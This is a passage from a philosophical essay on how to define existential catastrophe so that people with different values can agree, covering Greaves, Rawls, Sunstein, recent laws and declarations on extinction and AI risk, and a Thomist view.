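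Greaves's other main repair causes more trouble. She points out that *Homo sapiens* might evolve into a different species, or that enhanced posthumans or artificial intelligence might replace it, and argues that neither change would necessarily be a catastrophe "from the impartial point of view". She thinks that depends on whether the successors have the properties that make humans special. One is a much greater capacity for well-being than most other animals have. The other is intelligence, which has let humans raise their numbers and living standards and gives them the only realistic prospect of settling space. She also removes any reference to life "on Earth", since people might move elsewhere, but specifies that the life must have originated here, so that a surviving alien civilisation would not make up for the loss of ours. Her final wording is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating,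 intelligent, sentient life".

In the earlier example, conscious software gradually replaces people. Under Greaves's initial wording, this is an existential catastrophe because the human species is gone, but under her final wording it isn't, because intelligent, sentient life continues. The Thomist would insist on the species and the utilitarian on sentience, so the disagreement they had hoped to postpone returns as a dispute over what "human" means.

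Cremer and Kemp also favour a focus on the human species, but not for the Thomist's reasons. They object that the founding definitions of existential risk were never about humans as such. If scholars studied the future of *Homo sapiens* instead, they could approach it empirically and ask existing humans what sort of future they want. A utilitarian might accept this as a way to organise research and still deny that the end of a species matters in itself.

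The final wording also gives up much of what made extinction attractive as a criterion. To apply it, an observer has to know whether the software feels anything. Two people might watch the same machines spread through the galaxy, agree on every measurement, and still disagree about whether sentient life had ended. Greaves goes further in a footnote. She thinks that if machines that felt nothing took over and humanity died out, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the machines went on to create many beings with good lives. Extinction then becomes a rough proxy for the loss of value, which the committee was trying to do without.

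The best fix for the committee's purposes may be to count only cases that satisfy both wordings, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out early and leaves no intelligent, sentient successors. An asteroid or a pandemic that killed everyone would qualify, but the quiet Earth and replacement by happy software would not, so each member would have to leave out something they regard as ruin.

### Moving the disagreement

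Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition, one that uses no evaluative concepts, might have advantages. For example, scientists often discourage evaluative language, so they might discuss existential risk more readily without it. Greaves replies that researchers can still use an evaluative concept to choose which events to study, then study those events in more neutral terms. In practice this is close to Cremer and Kemp's division of labour, and the remaining dispute is largely over who gets to use the word "existential".

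As for the other possible advantage, Greaves thinks a descriptive definition only moves the disagreement between people with different values. They can agree about which events are existential catastrophes but will disagree about how bad those events would be. With an evaluative definition, they can agree that any existential catastrophe would be terrible but will disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear reason to think that either definition leads to more useful discussion.

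In politics, the descriptive arrangement does seem to have an edge, because governments fund programmes against particular events. Suppose a telescope programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If the Thomist counts only the eight billion or so people now alive, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the utilitarian also counts the $10^{16}$ people who might live on Earth in future, it saves ten billion. Each member $i$ will support a programme when

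$$\Delta p \times L_i > c$$

where $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of extinction, $L_i$ is the loss that member $i$ thinks extinction would involve, and $c$ is the good that the same money could do elsewhere. If the money could have saved 500 lives in hospitals, both members vote for the telescope. They disagree only when the alternative would save between 8,000 and ten billion lives. (A Thomist would not normally decide by multiplying lives, but the argument only requires that there be some price she would refuse to pay.)

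With an evaluative definition, both members would agree that $L_i$ was enormous, but they would list different catastrophes and so have different values of $\Delta p$. If they told an official to reduce existential risk, she could not report a single figure that both would accept. With the extinction-only definition she could, and the members would only have to argue about how much to pay. This helps less with expensive programmes, and not at all with people who would not regret extinction.

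Counting only extinction still relies on our own beliefs about value and about the facts. Greaves describes "going descriptive" as replacing evaluative words with descriptive ones that we believe pick out the important cases. In her unrealistic example, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which the world returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction. Requiring the loss to be permanent would exclude this case, but nobody minds because nobody expects it to happen.

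An extinction-only definition leaves out some cases that people would care about. Someone who thinks extinction is the only likely way to ruin the future loses nothing by accepting the definition, but someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is much more likely would say it omits most of the danger. If a government then gave existential risks special priority, it would rank dictatorship lower because of a definition that supporters had recommended as neutral.

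### Agreeing without a shared theory

People with very different values have signed texts about the survival of humanity. To work out what they agreed on, we need slightly more than Rawls's distinction between an overlapping consensus and a modus vivendi. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the 1990s that people often settle a practical question while leaving their deeper reasons aside, which he called an incompletely theorized agreement. Judges with opposed theories of law may agree about who should win a case, and perhaps about a modest principle that explains the result. People may agree to protect an endangered species because they love nature, because they want to use it, or for reasons they have never fully worked out. Sunstein also described the reverse, where people put an abstraction such as freedom of speech into a constitution and leave their successors to argue over how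 it applies.

Sunstein saw some value in this kind of silence. It lets people act together without first agreeing on fundamentals, and those who lose a particular case need not be told that their whole view of life is wrong.

An overlapping consensus requires more than an incompletely theorized agreement, because the parties must share principles that will guide them in new cases. The two concepts also differ in kind. Sunstein's term describes how much theory people share, whereas Rawls's contrast between an overlapping consensus and a modus vivendi concerns why people keep to what they have agreed. Two parties might sign the same vague sentence, one from conviction and the other because it currently suits its interests.

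Signatures alone are therefore weak evidence of a shared principle. What the parties did when one of them became strong enough to ignore the text, or when keeping to it required a large sacrifice, would be better evidence. Their stated reasons are some evidence too, particularly if they gave them to their own followers and not just to the press. We could also ask them about a case that the text doesn't mention. They would usually classify it the same way if they shared a principle, but would often disagree if they shared only a conclusion.

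### Laws and declarations

An early example is the Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 1997. In its third article, the states declared that present generations should strive to ensure the "maintenance and perpetuation of humankind", with due respect for human dignity. Many doctrines could support that. But the states added that nobody must undermine the nature and form of human life in any way. The Thomist could cite this against replacing people with software. Bostrom could hardly accept it, since he thought that permanently ruling out the transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

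So the states that endorsed survival also endorsed a view about what should survive, but they did not specify what the "nature and form" of human life are. This looks like Sunstein's agreement on an abstraction. One could test that by asking the same governments whether parents may make heritable genetic improvements to their children. If they gave similar answers, they would agree on more of a principle than they put into words.

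American legislators were more precise in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which appears in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This definition counts only extinction and includes none of Greaves's repairs. Read literally, it covers the heat death of the universe, and it leaves open whether humans would be extinct if they had posthuman descendants. Neither problem matters much to officials planning for threats such as supervolcanoes.

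The Act's definition of global catastrophic risk is less neutral. It covers the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Judging whether an event has set civilisation back requires some idea of what counts as progress, and the Thomist and the utilitarian disagree about that. Legislators could have avoided this problem by setting a threshold for deaths. Cremer and Kemp note that scholars often do so, using figures such as 10% of the world's population.

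The Act also has a third definition, for "global catastrophic and existential threats", which legislators changed before the bill passed. The bill first put before the U.S. Congress covered threats that could significantly harm or destroy human civilisation "or lead to human extinction". The enacted version drops the phrase about extinction and adds "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Extinction would presumably still qualify as harm to civilisation, so the change removes little. But a threat can now qualify without endangering the species, and the new wording suggests that the drafters were thinking mostly about power grids and water supplies. The Act likewise requires an assessment of "global catastrophic risk".

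Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, describes the Act as bipartisan, but its passage is weak evidence of an overlapping consensus. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence authorisation act, a huge bill that members support or oppose for many other reasons, so their votes reveal almost nothing about their views on human extinction. The law also requires very little. It mainly directs the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to consult other departments and report to Congress every ten years. A Republican who expects the Last Judgment and a Democrat who worries about future generations could both support that. The Act is therefore a fairly clear case of agreement on a particular measure. A vote to spend serious money on the report's recommendations would be better evidence of conviction.

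In the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), heads of state and government declared that they were "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks", but they did not define the phrase. Two sentences later they warned of "a future of persistent crisis and breakdown", which is closer to a collapse of order than to extinction. They also agreed that a nuclear war "would visit devastation upon all humankind". A government could accept all these statements whether it took existential risk to mean extinction, the loss of humanity's potential, or the loss of its own territory to the sea.

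The minutes of the United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) record that Russia, Belarus and Nicaragua proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact on non-interference in states' internal affairs. The African Group's motion to take no action on the amendment passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia's delegate had said that if the amendment failed, his country would dissociate itself from the consensus, especially on disarmament, the role of non-governmental organisations and the UN human rights office. Mexico's delegate said Mexico would also have liked to propose amendments but had accepted the text as the best available result.

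The Pact as a whole was a bargain, and the Assembly's president said openly that it embodied compromises on all sides, but every sentence in it need not have been one. None of the delegates who spoke against the text before its adoption objected to the passage on existential risk. Governments may have sincerely agreed with the passage, or they may have let it through because it committed them to nothing. Russia's delegate called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that", which favours the second explanation. We would learn more if a nuclear power gave up an advantage because of the danger to humanity when no rival could force it to.

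### Statements about AI

Two open statements about artificial intelligence come closer to a natural experiment, because meeting the later one's demand would require some signatories of the earlier one to give up a great deal.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. In its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the organisation explained that it kept the statement short to help people voice concern about the most severe risks, which they had found hard to do.

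This is one of the purest examples of the extinction-only approach. The signatories named one outcome and gave no reason for fearing it. They also did not say how likely it was or what anyone should do about it, so a company could sign without changing its plans.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, released a more demanding statement. Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They wanted the prohibition to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The institute's lists of notable signatories include researchers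 who work for the three companies, but not the companies' heads.

The company heads may have accepted only a modus vivendi, in which they would call extinction a priority for as long as this did not interfere with business. But a company head might also sincerely fear extinction and think that a prohibition would hand the technology to less careful developers, or that safety research requires building more capable systems. The 2023 sentence did not commit anyone to a view on those questions. One could tell these explanations apart by looking at how a company behaved when it was far enough ahead of its rivals to be able to stop.

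The 2025 signatories are more varied than those of 2023, and so are their reasons. They include the conservative media figure Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Pope's adviser on AI. Writing for the institute, Hardin (2026) quotes several of them in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Russell cites a significant chance of human extinction. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, fears for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt worries about companies that groom children and turn everyone into "slop junkies". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

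Most of these are moral reasons from different outlooks, so the agreement looks like more than a compromise between interests, although the institute had reason to choose quotations for its press release that showed the range of its support. But the signatories agreed on a policy, not on a concept of catastrophe, and the text of the statement does not mention extinction. They also describe the policy differently. Russell says that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and the institute's president, Max Tegmark, call it a ban.

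If scientists found a reliable way to control superintelligence, Russell would lose his stated reason for the prohibition, since he presents it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Moore would still have a reason to support it, because he also thinks that creating such machines is immoral. The two could remain allies only through the condition about public support, under which Moore could keep trying to persuade the public to refuse. They would probably disagree in a case like this, which is a good reason to call their agreement incompletely theorized. The agreement still has some value, since the case has not arisen and they may want the same law for years.

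The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) goes further beyond extinction, with 33 principles on matters from children's chatbots to legal liability. According to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026), a coalition drafted it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Bannon and Rice endorsed it too, along with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. It does not mention extinction, but it includes a principle against "societal lock-in" that is close to Ord's view. Under this principle, nobody may develop AI in ways that drastically narrow the futures open to humanity or permanently take away our control over them.

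Cremer and Kemp expected agreement to be much harder to reach on anything beyond extinction, yet a coalition that runs from Christian conservatives to trade unions has agreed on something very like the loss of humanity's potential. Two features of the declaration make this less surprising. The signatories say only that they "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so none of them has to accept any particular principle as written. The coalition is also closed to transhumanists. The preamble condemns an "influential fringe" that favours "altering or replacing humanity itself", and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, whom Hardin quotes, praises the principles as an alternative to a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families".

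The Thomist could comfortably sign this, but the utilitarian would be in the fringe. He might even argue that the text conflicts with its own principle about lock-in, because another principle forbids designing AI systems that would "deserve personhood". If that prohibition lasted, it would rule out nearly all of the $10^{52}$ lives he hopes for, and he would call it the most severe limit on humanity's options yet proposed.

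## A definition built from the interests citizens share

The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration agreed on more than survival, but it left out the utilitarian. A Rawlsian would instead look for something that the utilitarian and the Thomist both need as citizens, whatever else they want from the future. Porter and Gibbons take this approach, defining an existential catastrophe as an event that would "permanently destroy humanity's ability to develop and exercise our two moral powers".

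Rawls thought that every citizen has a fundamental interest in being able to exercise two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, which people use when they judge whether their society distributes rights and wealth fairly. The other is the capacity to form and revise a conception of the good, which they use when they decide to enter or leave a convent. Porter and Gibbons add that people can exercise neither power if they are dead or permanently trapped in a dystopia.

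Extinction therefore counts, and so does a system of universal oppression from which humanity could never recover. Even if its subjects were numerous, well fed and cheerful, such a system would be a catastrophe if they could never question the terms they lived under or choose another way of life. Neither judgment requires adding up anyone's welfare. Porter and Gibbons deny that their argument is utilitarian, because its purpose is to protect each citizen's moral interests, starting with her life. The definition doesn't use the $V$ in Greaves's formula, so the committee doesn't have to agree on it.

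Each committee member would have to give something up. On the quiet Earth, people still argue about justice and change their minds about how to live, so the utilitarian could not call it an existential catastrophe. If the happy software can reason about fairness and choose its own aims, the moral powers survive, and the Thomist would have to insist that they are no longer humanity's to call the outcome a catastrophe. Porter and Gibbons do not discuss successors of this kind.

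Because the definition requires a permanent loss, it faces the puzzle that Cotton-Barratt and Ord raised about a regime with a slight chance of escape. The rulers of a global tyranny would also presumably keep their own moral powers, so "humanity's ability" has to mean something like the ability of people in general.

### Why survival is a matter of basic justice

Porter and Gibbons use the thought experiment from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue that preventing existential catastrophe is a central question of justice.

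In the original position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes it, free and equal persons agree on the basic terms of cooperation for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about politics and psychology, but not their own wealth, talents, religion or place in history. Rawls argued that they would choose two principles. One guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The other allows social and economic inequalities only if there is fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities benefit the worst off.

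Porter and Gibbons start from Rawls's idea that society is a system of cooperation between citizens "from one generation to the next". Because the parties do not know which generation they belong to, they must choose principles they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Nobody would want earlier generations to have followed principles that left them a world in serious danger of destruction.

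Rawls worked this idea out in detail only for saving. His just savings principle requires each generation to do its fair share to maintain just institutions, and the wealth they depend on, for later generations. Mogensen explains in *The good news about just saving* that Rawls hoped this requirement would be modest, unlike those of the utilitarian tradition in economics. The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed a model in which the best policy was to save at least two thirds of economic output, which he thought would put an unacceptable strain on savers. Rawls requires saving only until a society can support just institutions. He seems to have assumed that later generations would be better off than earlier ones, so he did not ask what we owe people who might inherit a ruined world. Porter and Gibbons extend the principle to that case, since a generation can hardly preserve a just society for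 its successors if it lets humanity die out or fall into permanent tyranny.

The argument also relies on a remark by Rawls that his readers often overlook. He accepted that another principle comes before his two principles of justice, and that it requires society to meet citizens' basic needs, at least as far as they need this to understand and use their rights. People can make little use of liberty of conscience if they are starving, and none if they are dead. This principle doesn't by itself give existential risk any special standing, because malaria and road accidents threaten basic needs too. Existential risk differs because nobody could correct the failure to meet those needs afterwards.

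Porter and Gibbons add that the parties would care about existential risk even if they thought only about their own lifetimes. Even if Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years is ten times too high, the chance is still about one in sixty, and few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing. This is probably the most secure part of the argument, since it needs no theory of what we owe the unborn. But it covers only dangers that might arrive soon, so it would give nobody a reason to deflect an asteroid due in five hundred years.

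Rawls came closer to the subject in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, where he asks what interest a democratic government may take in family life. He answers that the law should support the institutions needed "to reproduce political society over time", including families, education and public health. He explains that political society "is regarded as existing in perpetuity", and later adds that the idea of a time when it will conclude its affairs and disband is "foreign to the conception of political society". Families must therefore raise citizens "in appropriate numbers to maintain an enduring society".

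Rawls treats the continuation of society as a political value, which a government may pursue without appealing to a religion or to total welfare. But he used it to limit what government may do. If the government's interest is only in "the orderly reproduction of society over time", it has no grounds for promoting monogamy as such or opposing same-sex marriage. Keeping a society going also takes far fewer citizens than the $10^{52}$ lives the utilitarian hopes for.

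It is less clear that Rawls gave anyone a reason to keep society going. He was describing how citizens should think of their society, as having no set end, while they work out fair terms for living in it. It does not follow that ending it would be unjust, any more than a chess club must stay open forever because its rules set no closing date. He was also writing about one society at a time, and a single society can end without anybody dying. Norway, for example, could join a federation and disappear as a separate society.

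### From the original position to an overlapping consensus

Porter and Gibbons argue from the original position of *A Theory of Justice*. They do not propose their definition as the object of an overlapping consensus, so using it that way goes beyond their argument. They mention Rawls's aim of a conception of justice that citizens could endorse from within their own doctrines, and they think almost everyone accepts that people's lives and basic needs matter. But the Thomist could agree with all that and still reject the original position, or deny that the moral powers are the right measure of ruin.

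Rawls came to think that his theory needed revision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes that *A Theory of Justice* gave the parties' motivation a Kantian interpretation, and that Rawls later found an inconsistency in the book. It had pictured a just society whose members largely shared their basic moral beliefs, which is unlikely if reasonable pluralism is true. Forst, in *Political Liberalism A Kantian View*, doubts that the later theory left Kant behind, though Rawls insisted that it had. In a 1998 letter included in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls called the Kantian reading of his view "a serious mistake". He also gave justice as fairness, his own theory, only "a minor role" as one liberal conception among several.

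Citizens can be reasonable in Rawls's later sense without using the original position to think about justice, so an argument about what the parties in that position would want may not persuade them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the moral-powers definition in politics. These citizens would need another reason to accept the definition, most obviously one based on the idea of the moral powers itself, which Rawls regarded as part of the ordinary democratic picture of a citizen.

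Whether a traditional believer can accept that picture depends on what it means to "revise" a conception of the good. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls distinguishes political autonomy, which includes legal independence and an equal share in political power, from moral autonomy, which Mill admired and which involves critically examining one's deepest ends. Rawls grants that many religious citizens may reject moral autonomy, and concludes that it is not a political value. The capacity to revise one's conception of the good seems uncomfortably close to moral autonomy. Someone who thinks it a sin to doubt her faith may not see why we should judge humanity's future by people's ability to doubt.

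She could still accept a narrower reading. Under Rawls's principles, the law does not treat apostasy as a crime, and members of a church are always free to leave it. A citizen can support this without admiring those who leave. Rawls gives the example of the legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im, who argues that Muslims should interpret Shari'a through Muhammad's earlier teachings in Mecca. On his reading, those teachings support complete freedom of choice in religion. An-Na'im expects non-Muslims to have their own reasons for accepting the same constitution, and Rawls calls this "a perfect example of overlapping consensus".

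But a citizen can accept the moral powers as a basis for rights without accepting that their loss would be ruin. Suppose that in three hundred years a single faith governs the world. Its people are peaceful and devout, and schooled so thoroughly that nobody can now conceive of leaving. The moral-powers definition would seem to put this future in the same category as human extinction. The Thomist might well object to such a future if she thinks faith has to be free. A stricter believer could think these people had found salvation. He can agree that no government may bring about such a world by force and still deny that it would be a catastrophe.

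A defender could answer that reasonable believers have already given up this future as a political aim. Rawls says that we must each "give up forever the hope of changing the constitution" to establish our own religion's dominance. A believer who has done that loses little if the state lists a permanent theocracy among the outcomes it tries to avoid. That seems right, and it may be enough for an agreement on policy, but some of the parties would then share the list without thinking that everything on it was a disaster.

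People who live outside democracies pose a harder problem. In the essay *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls left open whether his conception could extend to societies with different histories. A less demanding starting point might be acceptable in more societies. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, traces Rawls's political values to citizens' shared civil interests, which include personal security, an adequate social minimum, and equal liberties and opportunities. Someone who has never thought of herself as a free and equal citizen still wants to stay alive and have enough to eat. A definition based on security and subsistence alone would cover extinction and some kinds of collapse. It would not cover a comfortable tyranny, which is the main case that including the moral powers adds.

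### Whether anyone has to come after us

Suppose everyone alive freely decides to have no more children. Machines look after the last generation, who live well and die old. This is an existential catastrophe by the moral-powers definition, because nobody will ever exercise those powers again, but it is much harder to say whom it wrongs.

Porter and Gibbons consider an objection based on the non-identity problem. What we do now affects which people will exist later, so it is difficult to say that we have made any particular future person worse off. The parties in the original position represent a single, actual generation, and it is not obvious why they should care about people whom a catastrophe would prevent from existing. Porter and Gibbons reply that for Rawls our obligations to the future come from the nature of social justice, not from the claims of particular individuals. Social justice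 requires fair cooperation across time, and a generation that hands its successors a growing probability of catastrophe is not cooperating fairly.

This is a good reply when people inherit the danger. If we leave stockpiles of engineered viruses behind, the people who have to live beside them can complain, whoever they turn out to be. The reply does not apply to the childless generation, because no one inherits anything from it.

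The theory of saving has a similar gap. Rawls assumed that the parties know they are contemporaries and want as much as possible for themselves. Since their predecessors have already saved or failed to save, the parties would seemingly choose to save nothing. Rawls first avoided this result by supposing that the parties represent family lines and care about their descendants. He later replaced that assumption with the rule that they must want earlier generations to have followed the same principle, an idea he credited to a 1976 paper by Jane English. But because the parties know they exist, they also know that whatever their predecessors did about the risk of extinction, it didn't kill everyone. They therefore learn more about poverty and inherited danger than about extinction by asking what they would want those predecessors to have done.

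Rawls could have represented later generations by imagining an assembly of everyone who will ever live. He rejected the idea because he thought it would "stretch fantasy too far". Mogensen sees a deeper difficulty. The principles the assembly chose would affect who was ever born, so some members might choose principles under which they would never exist.

Mogensen also discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson that closely resembles the childless generation. Suppose the parties may choose a principle under which every generation saves nothing and leaves no descendants. Only one generation would then ever exist, and its members could consume everything. The parties might reason that, since this choice is open to them, they must be the first generation, and so vote for the principle. The veil of ignorance does not obviously rule this out, because its purpose is to stop people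 favouring themselves over others, and no one else would exist.

To solve this, Mogensen argues that the parties should use evidential decision theory, under which people choose the option they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. Under causal decision theory, they would instead choose the option they expect to have the best effects. Mogensen also argues that the parties should treat their choice purely as evidence about the world they already live in. They then cannot infer from their options that they are the first generation. If they choose to leave no descendants, they learn that they belong to a single, poor generation, whereas if they choose to save, they learn that there are many generations and that they may well live in one of the richer ones.

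Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Say that the first generation has a living standard of 10 if it consumes everything and 8 if it saves, and that its saving allows two later generations to reach 20 and 40. Parties who think they are equally likely to belong to any of the three would expect

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(8+20+40)\approx 22.7$$

from saving, against 10 from consuming everything, so they would save. But Rawls's parties are supposed to be very cautious. If they look only at the worst position they might turn out to occupy, saving gives them 8 and consuming everything gives them 10, and they would choose to have no descendants. Mogensen allows that the result depends on which rule of choice they follow.

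Even when the parties choose to have successors, their reason is that they would like to turn out to be somebody's rich successors. None of this shows that we would wrong possible people by failing to create them. The original position supports treating future people justly if there are any, and gives at most an indirect reason to ensure that some exist. For anything stronger, a Rawlsian has to rely on the remarks about perpetuity or let each doctrine supply its own reason.

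### Future people's freedom

Schmidt (2023), in *The freedom of future people*, argues more directly from liberalism to the importance of survival, without defining existential risk. He argues that liberals who value freedom now should value it for future people too, and that governments should often give particular attention to how much freedom people will have in the long run. He uses "freedom" to mean the options open to a person, so someone is free to do something only if she is able to do it. Extinction would leave future generations no options, and a permanent totalitarian regime would leave them very few.

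This list of disasters resembles the one that follows from the moral powers, but Schmidt reaches it by adding up. When he treats freedom as something to promote, he ranks outcomes by a sum over everyone's freedom, with extra weight for those who have least. If $f_i$ stands for the freedom of person $i$, the score of a future is

$$\sum_i g(f_i)$$

where $g$ rises with $f_i$, but more and more slowly. Every additional free person raises the total. By this measure the quiet Earth would fall enormously short of a galaxy full of free minds, and the utilitarian would recover most of what he gave up under the moral-powers definition. Rawls's citizens need the moral powers only to a minimum degree, whereas there is no level of freedom at which Schmidt's sum stops growing.

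Schmidt points out that freedom is valuable on many moral views and useful whatever people turn out to want, so it seems a natural object of overlapping consensus. But he explicitly sets public reason liberalism aside, and many people who value freedom do not think of it as a quantity to be maximized.

He also considers freedom as something to respect, assuming that we have a reason not to create people with very little freedom but no reason to create people with a great deal. The case against extinction is then much weaker, and applies mainly if people would lose their freedom as they died out. So liberals who start from freedom face the same difficulty about the childless generation. They can say that the world is better for containing more free people, which many citizens will reject, or that people have a claim to freedom once they exist, which has little bearing on a world without people.

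Schmidt's argument is stronger when it concerns the freedom of people alive now. He borrows the philosopher Maria Paola Ferretti's idea that imposing a risk on people makes them less free, even if the worst never happens. If your partner has decided to play Russian roulette with you in your sleep at some point this year, you can rely less on every plan you have made. A high risk of global catastrophe makes everyone's plans less reliable in the same way.

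He also draws on Samuel Scheffler, who argued that many of our projects, such as fundamental research and building good institutions, would lose much of their value if humanity could no longer have children. Defenders of the moral-powers definition could use this argument too. If Scheffler is right, members of a last generation would find it harder to pursue their conceptions of the good, so even in a voluntary extinction they might lose something they care about as citizens. The loss would vary from person to person, since a scientist halfway through a long research programme would lose more than a hermit.

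### Whether the definition threatens democracy

Porter and Gibbons developed their definition as part of an argument about democracy. Rawls's basic liberties include equal political liberty, which gives every citizen one vote and equal access to public office. Porter and Gibbons think that governments elected this way have three weaknesses. Most voters know little about politics, because learning takes effort and a single vote rarely matters. Voters also have little incentive to reason carefully, and may even lose friends if they do. Politicians seeking re-election prefer policies whose benefits voters will see soon. Existential risks are mostly complicated, individually unlikely and far off, which makes them easy for such governments to neglect.

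The parties in the original position know these general facts, so they have reason to doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. Porter and Gibbons conclude that the parties have some reason to drop equal political liberty as a requirement of justice and to permit experiments with other political systems. A society might give more power to well-informed citizens, or choose its legislators by lot. It would have to keep Rawls's other requirements, including liberty of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, so the argument does not justify existing autocracies.

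Porter and Gibbons add two caveats. They do not claim to know which system would minimise existential risk, or even that democracy would not. They also say only that the parties have some reason to drop the requirement, which other considerations might outweigh. The most important of these is Rawls's argument that political equality supports citizens' self-respect. (They think that arguments of this kind fail, but do not try to refute them.)

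Porter and Gibbons answer the more obvious objections. Democracies do better than dictatorships in many ways, but this may be because of their liberal institutions rather than their elections, and we can infer little from dictatorships about liberal systems that nobody has tried. They also doubt that reform would be enough. If a democracy appointed ombudspersons for future generations, as Ord has suggested, it might only replace "ignorant and irrational short-termism with ignorant and irrational long-termism".

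This argument would work against almost any liberty. Nobody knows that free scientific research, freedom of movement or a free press always minimises existential risk. Porter and Gibbons accept that the parties may have reason to drop other requirements if those also get in the way of reducing that risk. A citizen who had agreed to the definition could then find her liberties up for negotiation one at a time. She would have some protection, since a permanent loss of liberty might itself count as an existential catastrophe, but a loss lasting only a century would not count.

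The argument also fits Rawls's early theory much better than his later one. In *A Theory of Justice*, he allowed unequal political liberty if those with less of it would accept this in return for greater protection of their other liberties, and Porter and Gibbons follow that test. In *Public Reason Revisited*, democracy is closer to a premise. Rawls describes public reason as part of the idea of democracy and requires a reasonable doctrine to accept a constitutional democratic regime. He asks what reasons could satisfy reciprocity and also justify denying women the vote or requiring voters to own property, and he evidently expects no answer. Someone who takes the moral powers from this later theory, where the idea of an overlapping consensus belongs, cannot easily use them to show that democracy is optional.

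They can, however, keep the definition and reject the argument. The committee could adopt the definition on condition that safeguards respect equal political liberty. It would probably need this condition, because without it anyone who expected to lose political power under an expert government would have good reason to refuse the definition.

Porter and Gibbons deny that unequal political power would insult anyone. Rawls based citizens' equality on their having the moral powers to a minimum degree, and a society could accept that everyone has them while denying that equal votes are the best way to handle one difficult problem. Judicial review already gives judges a power other citizens lack. This may satisfy people who expect to pass the test for extra votes, but the Thomist may suspect that people like the utilitarian will write the test.

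She would also have no good way to check whether giving up political equality had bought the better protection of her life and other liberties that she was promised in return. Porter and Gibbons themselves point out that nobody can learn from experience which system deals best with existential catastrophes. Experiments could show only which governments tend to make informed decisions that take the long term into account. If a council of experts announced that it had cut the risk from one in six to one in ten, she would largely have to trust it, and she would no longer have an equal vote on whether to replace it.

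## Different reasons for preventing the same catastrophe

Porter and Gibbons looked for an interest that every citizen has. The Thomist and the utilitarian could aim for less by agreeing only on what to prevent, each for their own reasons. They did this when they voted for the telescope, much as Rawls's believer and Kantian did when they affirmed the same liberties. Nobody has to give up a doctrine or pretend to hold another. But this works only if people with opposed doctrines have reasons to prevent the same events, and we can find that out only by examining the doctrines one at a time.

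### A Thomist case against extinction

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, asks how much a Christian who follows Aquinas should care about human extinction. A utilitarian can answer with the same kind of arithmetic as for the telescope. Riedener imagines humanity surviving for a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time and each living for a century, for a total of $10^{17}$ lives. Raising the probability of that future by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a billion lives. Riedener doubts that Christian charity supports this reasoning, because he thinks charity is more about making people happy than about creating happy people. He bases his case on three other ideas in Aquinas instead.

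Riedener begins with natural law. Aquinas believed that God governs the universe by a plan, which we can partly infer from the inclinations God gave us. Like everything else, we tend to preserve ourselves. Like other animals, we have young and raise them, and as rational beings we want to know the truth about God. Natural law therefore requires us to have children, but this duty falls on humanity as a whole, so a nun does nothing wrong by having none. If humanity caused its own extinction, we would collectively fail in this duty and in every other part of our earthly purpose, since all of it depends on being alive. Nobody could put things right later. Riedener calls this "a total moral failure of us as a species".

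The second idea is humility. Aquinas thought the most serious sin was pride, which he defined as wanting an excellence beyond what God assigned to us. On this view, decisions about life and death belong to God. Riedener points out that in most scenarios of self-caused extinction, people would have built something they could not control, such as nuclear weapons or an engineered organism. They would have overestimated their control and accidentally prevented an astronomical number of lives. That number matters to utilitarians as a measure of lost happiness, but here it measures how far people had overreached.

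Third, Aquinas held that humans are the most valuable bodily creatures, because only they can know God and so bear his image. A standard utilitarian sees only a difference in degree between a world of flourishing societies and a world in which one lizard enjoys the sun, but on Aquinas's view the two differ in kind, because nothing in the lizard's world is like God in the way a person is.

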